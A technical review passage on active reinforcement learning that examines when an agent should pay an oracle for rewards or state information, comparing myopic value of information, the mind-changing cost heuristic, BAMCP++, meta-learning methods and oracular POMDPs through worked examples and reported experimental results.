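Suppose an agent has n rounds and two arms. The known arm gives a reward of 0.7 every round. The unknown arm gives a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent considers every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. Its estimate of that rate after s successes in m observations is therefore (s + 1)/(m + 2). The estimate starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 after one success and falls to 1/3 after one failure. Both updated estimates are below 0.7, so the agent would return to the known arm after a single observation, whatever the result. The formula therefore gives one query a value of zero, however many rounds remain.

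Two successes in a row raise the estimate to 3/4. Their probability is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. So consider a plan in which the agent plays the unknown arm and pays to see the result, gives up after a failure, and pays for a second look after a success. If both succeed, it plays the unknown arm for the remaining n − 2 rounds and gains 0.05 in each. The expected gain is

1/3 × 0.05 × (n − 2) = (n − 2)/60

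Let the query fee c be 0.5. The agent also expects to lose 0.2 on the first query by leaving the known arm for a round, so that query costs 0.7 in total. The second costs the 0.5 fee plus an expected loss of 0.7 − 2/3, or about 0.53, but the agent makes it only half the time. The plan's expected cost is therefore 0.7 + 0.27, or about 0.97. The expected gain equals this cost with 60 rounds ahead and exceeds it with more. With 1,000 rounds ahead, the plan has an expected net gain of nearly 16 points, which an agent that values one question at a time misses.

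The agent could also improve the plan by paying for a third look after two successes and returning to the known arm if it sees a failure. Asking is then worthwhile with 48 or more rounds. Part of the first question's value is the chance to ask better-informed questions later, which a one-step valuation leaves out.

Such one-step, or myopic, valuation is common because the alternative is laborious. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) explain in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* that exact valuation requires computing the value of every possible sequence of observations, so designers of expert systems have assumed that only one more test will follow, even when many are available.

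*Selecting Computations* (2012) studies an agent that can pay for calculations before it acts, and proves that whenever the myopic policy would pay for another calculation, the optimal policy would too. The same holds for questions, because if asking once and then acting beats acting now, a policy that may also ask again can do at least as well. A one-step value above the cost c is therefore sufficient reason to ask, but a value below c doesn't show that the agent should stop.

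*Selecting Computations* also proves an upper limit on the optimal policy's expected number of calculations, which is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. In the two-arm example, the unknown arm's true rate exceeds 0.7 with probability 0.3, and then by 0.15 on average, so knowing the rate would be worth 0.045 a round. Over 1,000 rounds this comes to 45 points, which limits the agent to 90 questions on average. With fewer than 12 rounds, even a perfect answer would be worth less than the 0.5 a question costs. Asking actually becomes worthwhile at 48 rounds, although judging one step at a time would rule it out for any number of rounds.

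### Answers that are worth more together

Many methods for choosing observations rely on diminishing returns (submodularity), meaning that each new observation adds less than it would have added earlier. If a measure of usefulness is submodular, an algorithm that always takes the most useful next observation reaches at least 63% of the best possible total. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) shows that the value of information is not submodular even in very simple models, because an agent may need several observations before it is convinced to change its action. In the two-arm example, all of the value comes from the second observation.

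This affects where the agent should ask as well as how often. Suppose an agent has two queries and two unknown arms, each with the same uniform prior. If it looks once at each arm, neither estimate can rise above 2/3, and the agent has learned nothing it can use. If it looks twice at one arm, it has a one-in-three chance of raising that arm's estimate above 0.7. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* describes the general pattern, in which an agent choosing the best of many identical-looking alternatives with a limited number of measurements often does better to ignore some of them completely than to measure all of them equally.

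In a related result from economics, Radner and Stiglitz showed in 1984 that the value of information can have increasing returns over some range. Their proof covered only finite numbers of states and signals. *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives conditions under which the result holds more generally.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, objects that the result depends on how one measures the quantity of information. On a measure he considers natural, returns never increase, because an average of two experiments is always itself a possible experiment. In the leaflet example, if information is measured by the flatmate's accuracy, the first few percentage points are worth nothing. If it is measured by the chance x that the owner is at home to give a perfect answer, its value is 0.6x, which is positive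 from the start. The objection is sound, but it doesn't solve the one-step agent's problem. Although a 50% chance of two observations is worth half as much as two observations, a single observation from an oracle that sells them one at a time is still worth nothing.

### Estimates that look past the next answer

For a bandit whose arms give rewards of 0 or 1, an exact calculation is possible in principle. Krueger and colleagues note that the number of belief states grows as n^(2K) for K arms and n rounds. Two arms and 1,000 rounds give on the order of a trillion states, so they looked for approximations.

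The knowledge gradient values an observation by how much the agent expects it to raise the estimated mean of the best arm. With one observation at a time, this is the myopic valuation again. A multi-step version values m observations of the same arm as a package, which is easy if beliefs and rewards follow normal distributions. Let Δ be the gap between the arm's estimated mean and that of a known rival, and s_m the standard deviation of what the estimate will be after m observations. The package is then worth

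s_m · [φ(Δ/s_m) − (Δ/s_m) · Φ(−Δ/s_m)]

per later round, where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The agent can try different values of m and ask if the package is worth more than its cost for any of them.

In the two-arm example, Δ is 0.2, s₁ is 0.167 and s₂ is 0.204. The formula gives two observations a value of 0.0177 a round, close to the true 1/60, or 0.0167. The true value of one observation is zero, but the formula gives 0.0094 because a normal distribution allows a single result high enough to change the agent's choice. Krueger and colleagues knew of no efficient way to calculate the multi-step version exactly for arms with rewards of 0 or 1, so they used the normal approximation.

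They also proposed a rule of their own, the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent pays to see the reward if and only if

c · m̂ < α · R̂

R̂ is the regret the agent expects if it commits now to the arm that looks best and never queries again. m̂ estimates how many queries in a row it would take to bring the second-best arm level with the best, and α is a positive number that the designer sets. While the inequality holds, a standard bandit algorithm chooses the arm. Once it no longer holds, the agent plays the arm that looks best to the end.

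The estimate they used is m̂ = 2 · min_i ((T_i + 1) · Δ̂_i)², rounded up and never less than 1, where T_i is the number of observations of arm i and Δ̂_i is how far it appears to trail the leader. The term is squared because random fluctuations over m observations add up to only about √m points. An arm that trails by Δ̂ after T observations is about TΔ̂ points behind in total, so closing the gap by luck takes a number of observations proportional to (TΔ̂)².

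Unlike the one-step rule, this rule compares the cost of all the questions needed to change the agent's mind with the total regret the agent stands to incur. But it assumes that those m̂ questions would remove all the regret, so it overvalues asking. In the two-arm example, R̂ is 0.045n. Before any observation, the formula gives m̂ = 1, although the agent needs two successes to change its mind. With α = 1, the agent would start asking at n = 12. With the correct m̂ of 2, it would start at n = 23, still less than half of 48. A smaller α corrects for this, but the designer has to find the right value.

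Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic over 10,000 rounds at query costs of 2 and 50. They compared it with the knowledge gradient and with two rules that ignore the cost, one that asks in round t with probability 1/t and another that stops asking once the bandit algorithm has settled on a single arm. The heuristic never quite beat the best of these, but its performance suffered less when the cost changed. In a bandit with six arms and a query cost of 2, it also did slightly better than stopping after a fixed number of queries, and the choice of α mattered much less than the choice of stopping time.

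### How often to ask about each reward

In an environment with several states, the agent must decide which rewards to ask about as well as when to stop asking. The simplest rule is to ask for the reward of each state-action pair (one action in one state) the first N times the agent visits it. Krueger and colleagues combined this rule with Thompson sampling, which chose the actions, and looked for a principled way to set N.

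Simulated query rollout, or SQR, chooses N by simulation. The agent samples possible environments from its belief state and, for each candidate N, simulates its own learning in each environment through every remaining episode. It then uses the N with the highest average return after query costs. Because this takes a lot of computation, a faster version, ASQR, lets the simulated agent learn the rewards it queries without traveling to the states where they occur. The agent can rerun ASQR at the start of each episode and lower N as fewer episodes remain.

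Both versions use the same N everywhere, so they spend as much on an unavoidable reward as on one that could change the agent's route. To treat rewards differently, Krueger and colleagues estimated the value of information for each one separately, by comparing an informed agent with an ignorant one:

VOI = E[V(π_inf) − V(π_ign)]

The expectation is over the environments the real agent considers possible, and V is the return that each agent's policy would earn there. In the greedy estimate, the ignorant agent has the real agent's current beliefs, and the informed agent has the same beliefs but also knows the exact value of the reward in question. In the omniscient estimate, the informed agent knows every reward, and the ignorant agent knows all but that one.

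An invented example shows how much these estimates can differ. One route gives a certain reward of 1.6. Another has two steps, each giving 0 or 1 with equal probability, for an average total of 1. Learning that one step gives 1 raises that average only to 1.5, still below 1.6, so the greedy estimate for each step is zero. The omniscient estimate is calculated as if the agent already knew the other step's reward. If both steps give 1, which happens a quarter of the time, learning this step's reward gains 0.4. The estimate is therefore 0.1 for each step, or 0.2 in total. Knowing both steps is worth only 0.1, so the omniscient estimate counts the same gain twice, while the greedy estimate misses that gain, as the one-step agent does.

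The agent turns either estimate into a number of queries with

N(s, a) = k · E · VOI / c

where E is the number of episodes left and k controls how eager the agent is to ask. With k = 1, the cost of the queries, N · c, equals E · VOI, which is everything the agent could expect to gain from knowing that reward perfectly. The setting is therefore the point at which asking would break even at best. The formula also takes no account of how noisy the reward is or how hard the state is to reach.

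Krueger and colleagues ran these methods in three environments for 4,096 episodes, at query costs of 1 and 10. The first environment was a 10-state chain with a reward only at the far end. The second, the "long-Y", also had length 10 and worked like Late Fork, so only the last two states were worth asking about. The third was a 4×4 grid with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 along the diagonal. For comparison, they included agents limited to 25 queries per state-action pair, or to the equivalent number in total, a limit the researchers had tuned by hand.

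The value-of-information methods did better on the long-Y because they didn't ask about unavoidable rewards. The ASQR methods did better on the chain and the grid, where the value-of-information agents earned more reward but asked so many questions that their total after query costs was lower, as one would expect at k = 1. The value-of-information agents also asked too little in the early episodes, when answers are most useful. Each estimate used a single environment drawn from the belief state, and in many draws even an important reward makes no difference to the best policy.

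On the chain with a query cost of 10, an agent that never asked did remarkably well. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task and a prior that was too optimistic about the rewards. They warn against treating the tests as a rigorous evaluation of the algorithms. The results support asking about some rewards more than others and adjusting the number of questions as fewer episodes remain, but they don't establish which method does this best.

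Schulze and Evans later tested a version of the mind-changing cost heuristic in environments with several states. Since m̂ is hard to estimate there, they replaced it with a fixed number μ, and the agent asked whenever

c · μ < E · (Q_max − V̄)

Q_max is the most that any policy could earn in an episode, and V̄ is what the best policy found so far earns. Schulze and Evans used the highest total reward possible in an episode as their upper bound on Q_max, which even the best policy may be unable to reach. If the best policy earns 0.6 and the bound is 1, an agent with c = 0.5 and μ = 1 keeps asking until the last episode. Without tuning, the heuristic made the agent ask far too many questions. In eight of nine comparisons, it scored lower than the rule of asking on the first N visits, even after Schulze and Evans tuned it separately for each kind of environment. On 25 random environments with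 five states and three actions, the heuristic scored 48.5 and the first-N rule scored 55.7.

The tests suited the plain rule because every reward was 0 or 1, which limits its variance, and the best actions were rarely almost equal. One value of N therefore worked in all of them. Schulze and Evans point out that two rewards in the same environment could have variances of 1 and 1,000. An agent would need a thousand times as many answers to learn the average of the second as precisely as that of the first.

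## Planning through imagined answers

The heuristics described so far give an otherwise ordinary learning agent a separate rule for asking questions. An agent that plans over its own belief states needs no such rule, because it treats a question as one more action, with an immediate penalty and later consequences.

### Belief as part of the state

A Bayes-adaptive MDP is an MDP whose states are pairs (s, b), where s is the state of the world and b is the agent's belief state. In active reinforcement learning, each action is also a pair (i, a), where a is an ordinary action and i is 1 if the agent pays to see the reward and 0 if it doesn't. After acting, the agent sees the next state s′ and a signal z, which is the reward if it paid and a blank otherwise. Schulze and Evans write the blank as ⊥.

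Let M stand for any environment the agent considers possible, with its own transitions and rewards. The probability of seeing s′ and z is an average over these environments, weighted by the agent's belief in each:

P(s′, z | s, b, i, a) = Σ_M b(M) · P_M(s′, z | s, i, a)

Bayes' rule then gives the new belief:

b′(M) = b(M) · P_M(s′, z | s, i, a) / P(s′, z | s, b, i, a)

An agent that doesn't question the oracle always gets a blank, whatever the environment, so the blank cancels out of Bayes' rule and the agent learns only from the next state, s′. When a planner imagines a future, it must still add the unseen reward to that future's total, but it must not let the imagined agent learn from that reward.

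The agent doesn't know the real environment, but it knows everything about this larger problem, including how its beliefs would change after any answer. With t steps left, its best expected return is

V_t(s, b) = max over (i, a) of { E_b[r] − c · i + Σ P(s′, z | s, b, i, a) · V_(t−1)(s′, b′) }

where the sum runs over every possible s′ and z. A policy that achieves this return is Bayes-optimal. No policy that starts with the same information does better on average over the environments the agent considered possible at the outset.

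Suppose the household robot finds a supermarket leaflet on each of two evenings. As before, throwing one away earns 1 point if such leaflets are rubbish (a 70% chance) and loses 2 if they aren't. After each decision, the robot can give up 0.5 points to see its score.

If the robot throws the first leaflet away without asking, it sees a blank and its belief doesn't change. Throwing away a leaflet earns 0.1 points on average, so the expected total for both is 0.2. If the robot throws the first leaflet away and asks, there is a 0.7 probability that it sees a score of 1 and earns another point by throwing the second leaflet away. There is a 0.3 probability that it sees −2 and puts the second leaflet in the drawer for 0 points. After subtracting 0.5 points for asking, the expected total is 0.1 − 0.5 + 0.7 = 0.3, which is more than 0.2, so the robot should ask. To calculate this, it needs to know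 how likely each answer is, what it would believe after each one and how it would use that belief on the second evening.

Longer problems quickly become too large to write out. In a bandit with two arms and rewards of 0 or 1, each round has six possible outcomes, because either arm can produce a 0, a 1 or a blank. Over 15 rounds, that makes about 470 billion possible histories, compared with about a billion for an ordinary bandit, which has no blanks.

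### Searching the tree by simulation

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) introduced Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning (BAMCP), an algorithm that concentrates on the promising parts of such a tree. Before each real step, the agent simulates many futures and then takes the action with the highest average return. It uses the actual outcome to update its belief, then searches again.

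Each simulation starts by drawing one environment from the agent's belief state and uses it to the end. In one simulation, the robot's owner regards leaflets as rubbish, and in another, she collects the coupons. The algorithm then selects its way down the part of the tree it has already built. At a node n, it takes the action a with the highest value of

Q(n, a) + u · √(log N(n) / N(n, a))

Here Q(n, a) is the average return of earlier simulations that took action a at node n, N(n, a) is the number of those simulations, and N(n) is the number of simulations that have passed through the node. The constant u controls how strongly the search favours actions it has rarely tried. The same optimism fails in an active bandit, but here the algorithm receives every simulated return without having to query the oracle.

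When the simulation reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree, the algorithm adds one node to the tree. In the rollout, a fast and simple policy then plays on to a fixed depth. For this policy, Guez and colleagues used an ordinary Q-learner trained on the agent's real experience, and in their experiments it acted at random half the time. After the rollout, in the backup step, the algorithm includes the simulated return in the average for every action it took inside the tree.

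The agent doesn't need to apply Bayes' rule during a simulation, which saves a lot of computation. The result is still correct, as in the example of the robot whose flatmate is right 80% of the time. In 1,000 simulations, the robot draws about 700 worlds where the leaflet is rubbish and 300 where someone wants it. The flatmate says "rubbish" in 560 of the first group and 60 of the second, so 620 simulations follow that branch. The leaflet really is rubbish in about 90% of them, which matches the probability that Bayes' rule gives after that answer.

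With enough simulations, BAMCP's estimates come as close as desired to the Bayes-optimal values. It also did well in practice on ordinary reinforcement learning tasks. On the larger of two grid tasks, it earned 32.7 points, compared with 21.8 for the best of three competing algorithms.

Schulze and Evans adapted BAMCP to active reinforcement learning, where the agent is uncertain about rewards as well as transitions. In the search tree, a simulated query subtracts the query cost c and adds a branch for each possible reward. The rollout policy never queries, because it doesn't learn during the rollout and so could not use an answer.

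### A vicious circle in the simulations

The adapted BAMCP converges to the best policy as the number of simulations goes to infinity, but with a realistic number it asks far too rarely. Schulze and Evans tested it on a bandit whose two arms gave 1 point with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, at a query cost of 0.5. Over 30 rounds, a Bayes-optimal agent always asks in the first few, but BAMCP almost never did. Over 50 rounds, it did ask, but with low probability.

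The problem arises in the rollouts, which are played by a Q-learner that learns only from rewards the real agent has queried. Until the agent queries some, the Q-learner has no information about the rewards, and it doesn't use answers received earlier in the simulation. Simulated questions therefore don't lead to higher returns, so the real agent doesn't ask, and the Q-learner never gets the data that would improve it.

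In the leaflet example, suppose the tree covers only the first evening and the rollout chooses the second evening's action by tossing a coin. Without a question, the simulated total averages 0.1 for the first evening plus 0.05 for the second, or 0.15. With a question, the second evening averages 0.5 after an answer of 1 and −1 after an answer of −2. Weighted by the probabilities of the answers, that is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.05, the same as without a question, so the total is 0.1 − 0.5 + 0.05 = −0.35. Asking therefore looks worse by its full price of 0.5, as it does to a learner without memory, although it is actually better by 0.1.

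Having some real experience doesn't fully solve the problem. If one arm gives a reward ten times out of ten in a simulation, the rollout is still just as likely to choose the other. The tree distinguishes between answers because each leads to its own node, but it grows by only one node per simulation, so most of a long future lies outside it.

BAMCP has the same weakness when the agent can observe rewards without querying. In the standard Double-Loop test, an agent can go round either of two loops, and the better one gives its reward only if the agent completes it. BAMCP had done very well on loops of length four, but when Schulze and Evans lengthened them to ten, it did no better than a simple Q-learner. A long loop that looks poor so far is worth exploring because the agent could repeat it many times if it turned out well. A simulation that doesn't include those repetitions leaves out this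 benefit.

### Rollouts that learn during the simulation

Schulze and Evans made two changes to the original algorithm and called the result BAMCP++. One change is to the Q-learner, which the original keeps fixed throughout a simulation. BAMCP++ makes a fresh copy of it for each simulation and trains that copy on the rewards the simulated agent observes by querying. If a simulated query shows that an arm gave a reward, the copy raises its estimate for that arm and chooses it more often in the rollout. The simulated return then includes some of the benefit of querying. These rollouts are slower, so the agent can run fewer of them in the same time.

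The other change, delayed tree expansion, makes the search less sensitive to unlucky rollouts. A single rollout is a very noisy estimate, and a few unlucky ones can give a query such a low average that the search seldom tries it again. BAMCP++ therefore runs several rollouts from a new node before it starts choosing among that node's actions. The average of 25 independent rollouts, for example, has a fifth of the random error of one. Neither change affects what the algorithm finds in the limit, because the tree eventually covers every possible future.

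On the same two-arm bandit, with 200,000 simulations and up to 40 rounds, BAMCP++ mostly scored close to an agent that asks three questions and always plays the better arm. Over 40 rounds, that agent would average 30.5 points, which is 32 from the arm minus 1.5 for the questions. The original BAMCP scored closer to random play, which would average 20.

BAMCP++ performed worse with 15 rounds or fewer. Both algorithms started with the belief that each arm was probably either very good or very bad, so one success raises the estimate for an arm from 0.5 to 0.75 and one failure lowers it to 0.25. After a failure, the agent can switch to the other arm, which is still at 0.5. One answer therefore raises the expected reward in every later round from 0.5 to 0.625. Asking subtracts 0.5 from the total reward, which the agent can expect to recover after four rounds. With 12 rounds, the Bayes-optimal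 agent would ask, but BAMCP++ performed below the optimum. With 15, it still estimated a higher value for not asking after 100,000 simulations.

Schulze and Evans explain that asking the oracle is best only if the agent makes no mistakes afterward, but most simulated futures that begin with a question include some. A simulated agent that used the answer in only a quarter of the later rounds and chose at random in the rest would need 16 rounds instead of four to recover the price of the question.

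### Where the search runs out

Schulze and Evans also ran BAMCP++ on two sizes each of Late Fork and Early Fork, and on the 25 random environments where asking on the first N visits (First-N) had beaten the mind-changing cost heuristic. The table gives average returns for the random environments and the larger version of each fork.

| Environment | BAMCP++ | First-N | Mind-changing heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
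| 25 random environments | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late Fork, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| Late Fork, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 45.2 | 42.1 |
| Early Fork, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Early Fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

On the random environments, BAMCP++ earned more without asking more questions, which suggests it chose them better. It also had an advantage because its initial beliefs matched the distribution the experimenters drew the environments from. First-N could use that distribution only through its choice of N.

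On the forks, BAMCP++ scored highest in all four tests with 30 episodes, and First-N scored highest in all four with 50. The largest gap was on the longest task, where BAMCP++ scored 32.9 out of a possible 50 and First-N scored 42.9. That task has only ten states, but 50 episodes of five steps each require planning over 250 steps, and BAMCP++ still ran 200,000 simulations per decision. A longer run gives First-N more time to benefit from the same answers. It also makes an answer more valuable to BAMCP++, but BAMCP++ has to search a much larger tree to find that value.

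These results date from 2018 and concern problems small enough to list every state in a table. Later planners have extended parts of the approach. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, gave an agent several oracles with different prices and accuracies. In one of their examples, the agent pulls an arm and receives an apple or a banana, but it can't see that apples are worth 8 points and bananas 2. It can give up a turn to ask a teacher which of two items is better. A teacher whose rationality is β prefers item i to item j with probability

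e^(β·U(i)) / (e^(β·U(i)) + e^(β·U(j)))

where U is the item's true worth. If the items are worth 8 and 1, a teacher with β = 0.01 picks the better one only 52% of the time, while one with β = 50 is almost always right. The planner uses these probabilities to simulate each teacher's answers.

Like BAMCP++, Freedman and colleagues' method needed more than a generic rollout, so they designed rollout policies for the problem. It did better than methods that ask only during a fixed initial period. Choosing which teacher to ask also worked better than choosing only when to ask. However, they kept the set of possible reward functions small so that the agent could update its beliefs exactly.

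For large problems, the agent also has to learn an approximate way of updating its beliefs. de Vries, He and colleagues (2026), in *VariBASed*, trained a neural network to do this and used it inside a planner that simulates many futures in parallel. In a gridworld with unknown rewards, raising the planning budget from 8 simulated futures of one step to 32 of four steps improved performance considerably. On a task of finding the best value of an unknown function, more simulated futures made performance slightly worse. The comparison method didn't learn at all, possibly because they tuned it poorly. They call the results preliminary. Their agent also sees its rewards for free, so the experiments don't test whether it would pay for them.

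### A policy with memory

An agent can also learn when to ask without simulating answers. It practises on many related tasks and keeps a memory of what has happened so far in the current one, including any answers, so an answer can change any later action. If practice runs in which the agent asked tend to yield more total reward, ordinary reinforcement learning makes asking more likely. The memory serves as the belief state, which a learner without memory lacks.

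Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained agents this way in *RL²*. They used a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next. At each step, the network receives the current observation and the previous action and reward. Training groups several episodes of one task into a trial. The network keeps its memory throughout the trial and loses it when a new task begins, while its weights change slowly over many trials.

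With five arms and 100 rounds, the network averaged 78.7 points, about the same as the 78.3 for the Gittins index, a method based on the exact Bayesian solution. With 50 arms and 500 rounds, the network scored 438.9 and the Gittins index scored 463.7. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, it performed as well as the index. The network could therefore carry out the better policy, but reinforcement learning hadn't produced it.

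This training rewards a question only if the practice trials are long enough to include its benefit. In Schulze and Evans's bandit, one answer adds 0.125 points to each later round, and asking deducts 0.5. A network trained on four-round trials would correctly learn never to ask, and would still not ask if it then ran for a thousand rounds. Heavy discounting has a similar effect. With a discount factor of 0.5, all later rounds together count as much as one undiscounted round, so the answer adds at most 0.125 points however long the trial.

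The benefit of a question often comes in a later episode. Suppose each evening is an episode for the household robot. If training counts each evening's return separately, or clears the robot's memory overnight, asking a question on Monday that would help on Tuesday only lowers the robot's return. Duan and colleagues avoid this by keeping the agent's memory between episodes and adding up rewards over the whole trial. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that maximising reward over several episodes implicitly requires the agent to explore as early as possible.

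*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) made the belief state explicit. One network turns the agent's history into a probability distribution over possible tasks. It learns to do this during training, when a second network uses the distribution to predict past and future states and rewards. The policy chooses actions based on the current state and this distribution, without planning. In a gridworld with a hidden goal, the agent searched the possible squares systematically and matched the best possible behaviour from the third episode. Thompson sampling, which repeatedly guesses one location and heads for it, took six episodes to do so.

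### Learning to request a label

In the experiments just described, rewards were free. In *Active One-shot Learning*, Woodward and Finn (2017) penalised the network for requesting answers. They showed it 30 images of handwritten characters, one at a time, drawn from three classes it had not seen before. For each image, it could predict one of three labels or request the correct one, which arrived with the next image. A correct prediction earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and a request lost 0.05. Classes and labels changed from episode to episode, so the network couldn't memorise the labels during training and had to learn how to use the answers.

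The trained network requested labels for 7.2% of images, about two per episode, and was right on 81.8% of the images it labeled itself. Two answers can be enough for three classes, because the remaining label must belong to the third.

To check that the network wasn't requesting labels only at the start, Woodward and Finn showed it five or ten images of one class followed by one of another. It often requested a label for the first image and again when the new class appeared. This second request was equally common whether the new class came sixth or eleventh, so the network was responding to an unfamiliar image and not following a fixed schedule.

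Raising the penalty for a wrong prediction made the network request more labels. At a penalty of 20, it requested 60.6% of the labels and predicted 92.8% of the rest correctly. A network that had to predict every image, but received the true label afterwards, reached 91.0% accuracy. The comparison favours the first network because it could request labels for hard images instead of predicting them.

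The network also requested too few labels, given the penalties for wrong predictions. With a penalty of 20, its predictions earned 0.928 − 0.072 × 20 = −0.51 points on average, so requesting every label and losing 0.05 points each time would have been much better. The same was true at a penalty of 10. Either training hadn't finished or the network was too confident about unfamiliar characters.

This task also makes asking unusually easy to learn, because asking scores better than guessing even before the label helps with any later image. When an image from the first class appears, a random guess is right one time in three and loses a third of a point on average, while a request loses only 0.05.

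Training also requires the correct label for every prediction, whether or not the network requested it, because the prediction has to be scored. Woodward and Finn's network made about 150 million decisions to predict or request a label during training, all on images whose labels the experimenters already had. This kind of training can reduce the number of questions on new tasks only if someone has already supplied the answers for many similar tasks.

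### When training discourages exploration

In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) studied tasks in which exploring means giving up reward at first. In one task, one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while the others average 0 but some give much more. Over 100 rounds, an agent should give up the certain reward for a while to find the best arm, then stay with it. Four of five networks trained by the *RL²* method learned to take the certain 0.5 every time and scored 50 points, while Thompson sampling averaged 123.3.

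The cause resembles the vicious circle in BAMCP, but here it arises during training. Early on, the network doesn't reliably return to an excellent arm after finding it, so exploring lowers its total reward. Training then makes it explore less, and without exploration it can't learn to use what it finds. When Norman and Clune reduced the guaranteed reward to 0, so that exploring no longer meant giving anything up, the same method did well.

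A question that costs c has the same structure. The agent pays immediately and benefits only if it acts on the answer, so a network that hasn't learned to use answers may learn to stop asking. This is an inference, since seeing rewards was free in these experiments. But it would explain why the label task, where asking helps immediately, is a weak test of whether a network can learn to ask when the benefit is delayed.

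Norman and Clune train two policies. The exploit policy is trained to earn as much as possible in one episode, using what earlier episodes revealed. The explore policy is rewarded when the exploit policy does better after an exploration episode, not for the rewards it collects itself. After training, a search finds how many episodes to explore before switching. On the bandit where one reward is certain, the method averaged 127.7 points. In mazes where most prizes were penalties, agents trained with two of three earlier methods learned to spin on the spot, and the best of the three methods averaged 0.07. Norman and Clune's method averaged 0.47, against an upper limit of 0.64.

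Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, had described the same circularity using the example of a robot chef. The robot has no reason to look for ingredients until it can cook, and it can't learn to cook until it finds them. They give each practice kitchen an identification number. A cooking policy uses the number to learn where things are in that kitchen, so it doesn't have to search. Training also penalises it for using information it doesn't need. A separate exploration policy then learns to search a kitchen without a number for only the information the cooking policy found useful. On their test problems, this method obtained 90% more reward than earlier ones.

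Neither solution directly teaches an agent which questions are worth paying for. Liu and colleagues don't count rewards from the exploration episode, so a query fee charged there would have no effect. In Norman and Clune's method, the final search would account for the fee when choosing the number of exploration episodes, but nothing would train the explore policy to ask fewer questions within an episode. The policy is also trained to value each episode only by the one that follows, so it can miss discoveries that help only in combination, much as an agent does when it values one question at a time.

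Norman and Clune raise a similar concern about safety. Their explore policy ignores penalties, so a robot chef trying a new recipe might endanger people in the kitchen. They suggest adding a penalty for dangerous actions when training the explore policy. A designer could add a query fee in the same way, but if the fee applied before the exploit policy had learned to use answers, the agent could again learn not to ask.

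## Oracles that reveal the state, and oracles that are not always available

The agents described so far know what state they are in and pay to find out how good it is. Many other agents don't know what state they are in. A hospital's courier robot, for example, may know exactly what to do in every corridor but not which corridor it is in. It needs an oracle that describes the current state, and these descriptions go out of date as the robot moves, while answers about rewards usually stay valid.

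### A fee for knowing the state

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent doesn't see the state. It acts on its belief state, using observations that depend on the true state, such as readings from a noisy sensor. *Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Armstrong-Crews and Veloso, 2007) studies an extreme case in which the only observations come from an oracle, which tells the agent its exact state for a fixed fee, wherever the agent is. The oracle may be a person or a very accurate sensor. At each step the agent either acts or consults the oracle.

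Suppose the courier robot has post for a doctor who works behind one of two doors, and it is 80% sure that she is behind the left one. Leaving the post at the wrong door loses 10 points, so without asking, its expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. Reception knows the right door, so a call removes this expected loss, which makes the answer worth 2 points. If a call deducts 1 point, the robot should make it. With that deduction, it should call whenever it is less than 90% sure of the right door.

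In a longer task, the agent makes the same comparison with the values of known states. Let V(s) be the best expected return from state s when the agent knows that it is in s, and b(s) the probability it assigns to s. If the state doesn't change while the oracle answers, consulting is worth

−c + γ Σ_s b(s) · V(s)

The factor γ appears because a consultation takes a step. The agent consults if this value is more than it can expect from acting first. Nothing else reveals the state, so the agent's beliefs between two consultations depend only on its own actions, and its plan is a list of actions up to the next consultation. The oracle's answer then makes everything earlier irrelevant. Armstrong-Crews and Veloso designed an algorithm around this separation between gathering information and acting. On a new test problem, it handled hundreds of thousands of state-action combinations and far outperformed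 an earlier approximate method.

An agent that asks about rewards can eventually stop asking. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* that an agent may have to ask about the state forever, even if it knows exactly how the world works, because the state keeps changing randomly.

Suppose there is a 5% chance each night that the doctor swaps rooms, and the robot never learns whether it chose the right door. If it delivers without calling again, its expected loss is 0.5 points one day after the last call, 0.95 after two days and 1.36 after three. A robot that considers only today's delivery calls when this loss exceeds the 1 point deducted for a call. It therefore calls every third day and loses 0.82 points a day on average, including the deductions for calls. Calling every second day would reduce the average loss to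 0.75 points a day, because each call also makes the next day's delivery more reliable.

### A learned model in place of measurements

The robot in this example knows how often the doctor moves, but in active measure reinforcement learning the agent has to learn how the world works while deciding when to look at it. Bellinger and colleagues always show the agent its reward but penalize it for measuring the next state. At each step, the agent uses ordinary Q-learning to choose both an action and whether to measure. When it measures, it records which state followed the action. When it doesn't, it samples a likely next state from these records and treats it as the true one. Measuring starts with a slightly higher value than not measuring, so the agent measures first and builds up its records.

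On a chain of 11 states with predictable transitions, the agent learned to replace all its measurements with estimates in fewer than 30 episodes. The savings were smaller on Frozen Lake, a grid of 64 squares with holes in the ice. There the agent averaged 18.5 steps per episode and measured after 10.5 of them, while ordinary Q-learning averaged 14.0 steps and had to measure after each one. At 0.01 points per measurement, the agent saved about 0.035 points an episode but took 4.5 more steps.

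The method had more trouble on slippery ice, where the same action didn't always have the same result. An agent that stops measuring too early loses track of its position and updates the Q-values of the wrong states. To give the records time to become accurate, Bellinger and colleagues had to raise the initial value of measuring to 10, in a task where reaching the goal earns 1 point. With that change, the agent didn't begin to measure less until after about 1,000 episodes.

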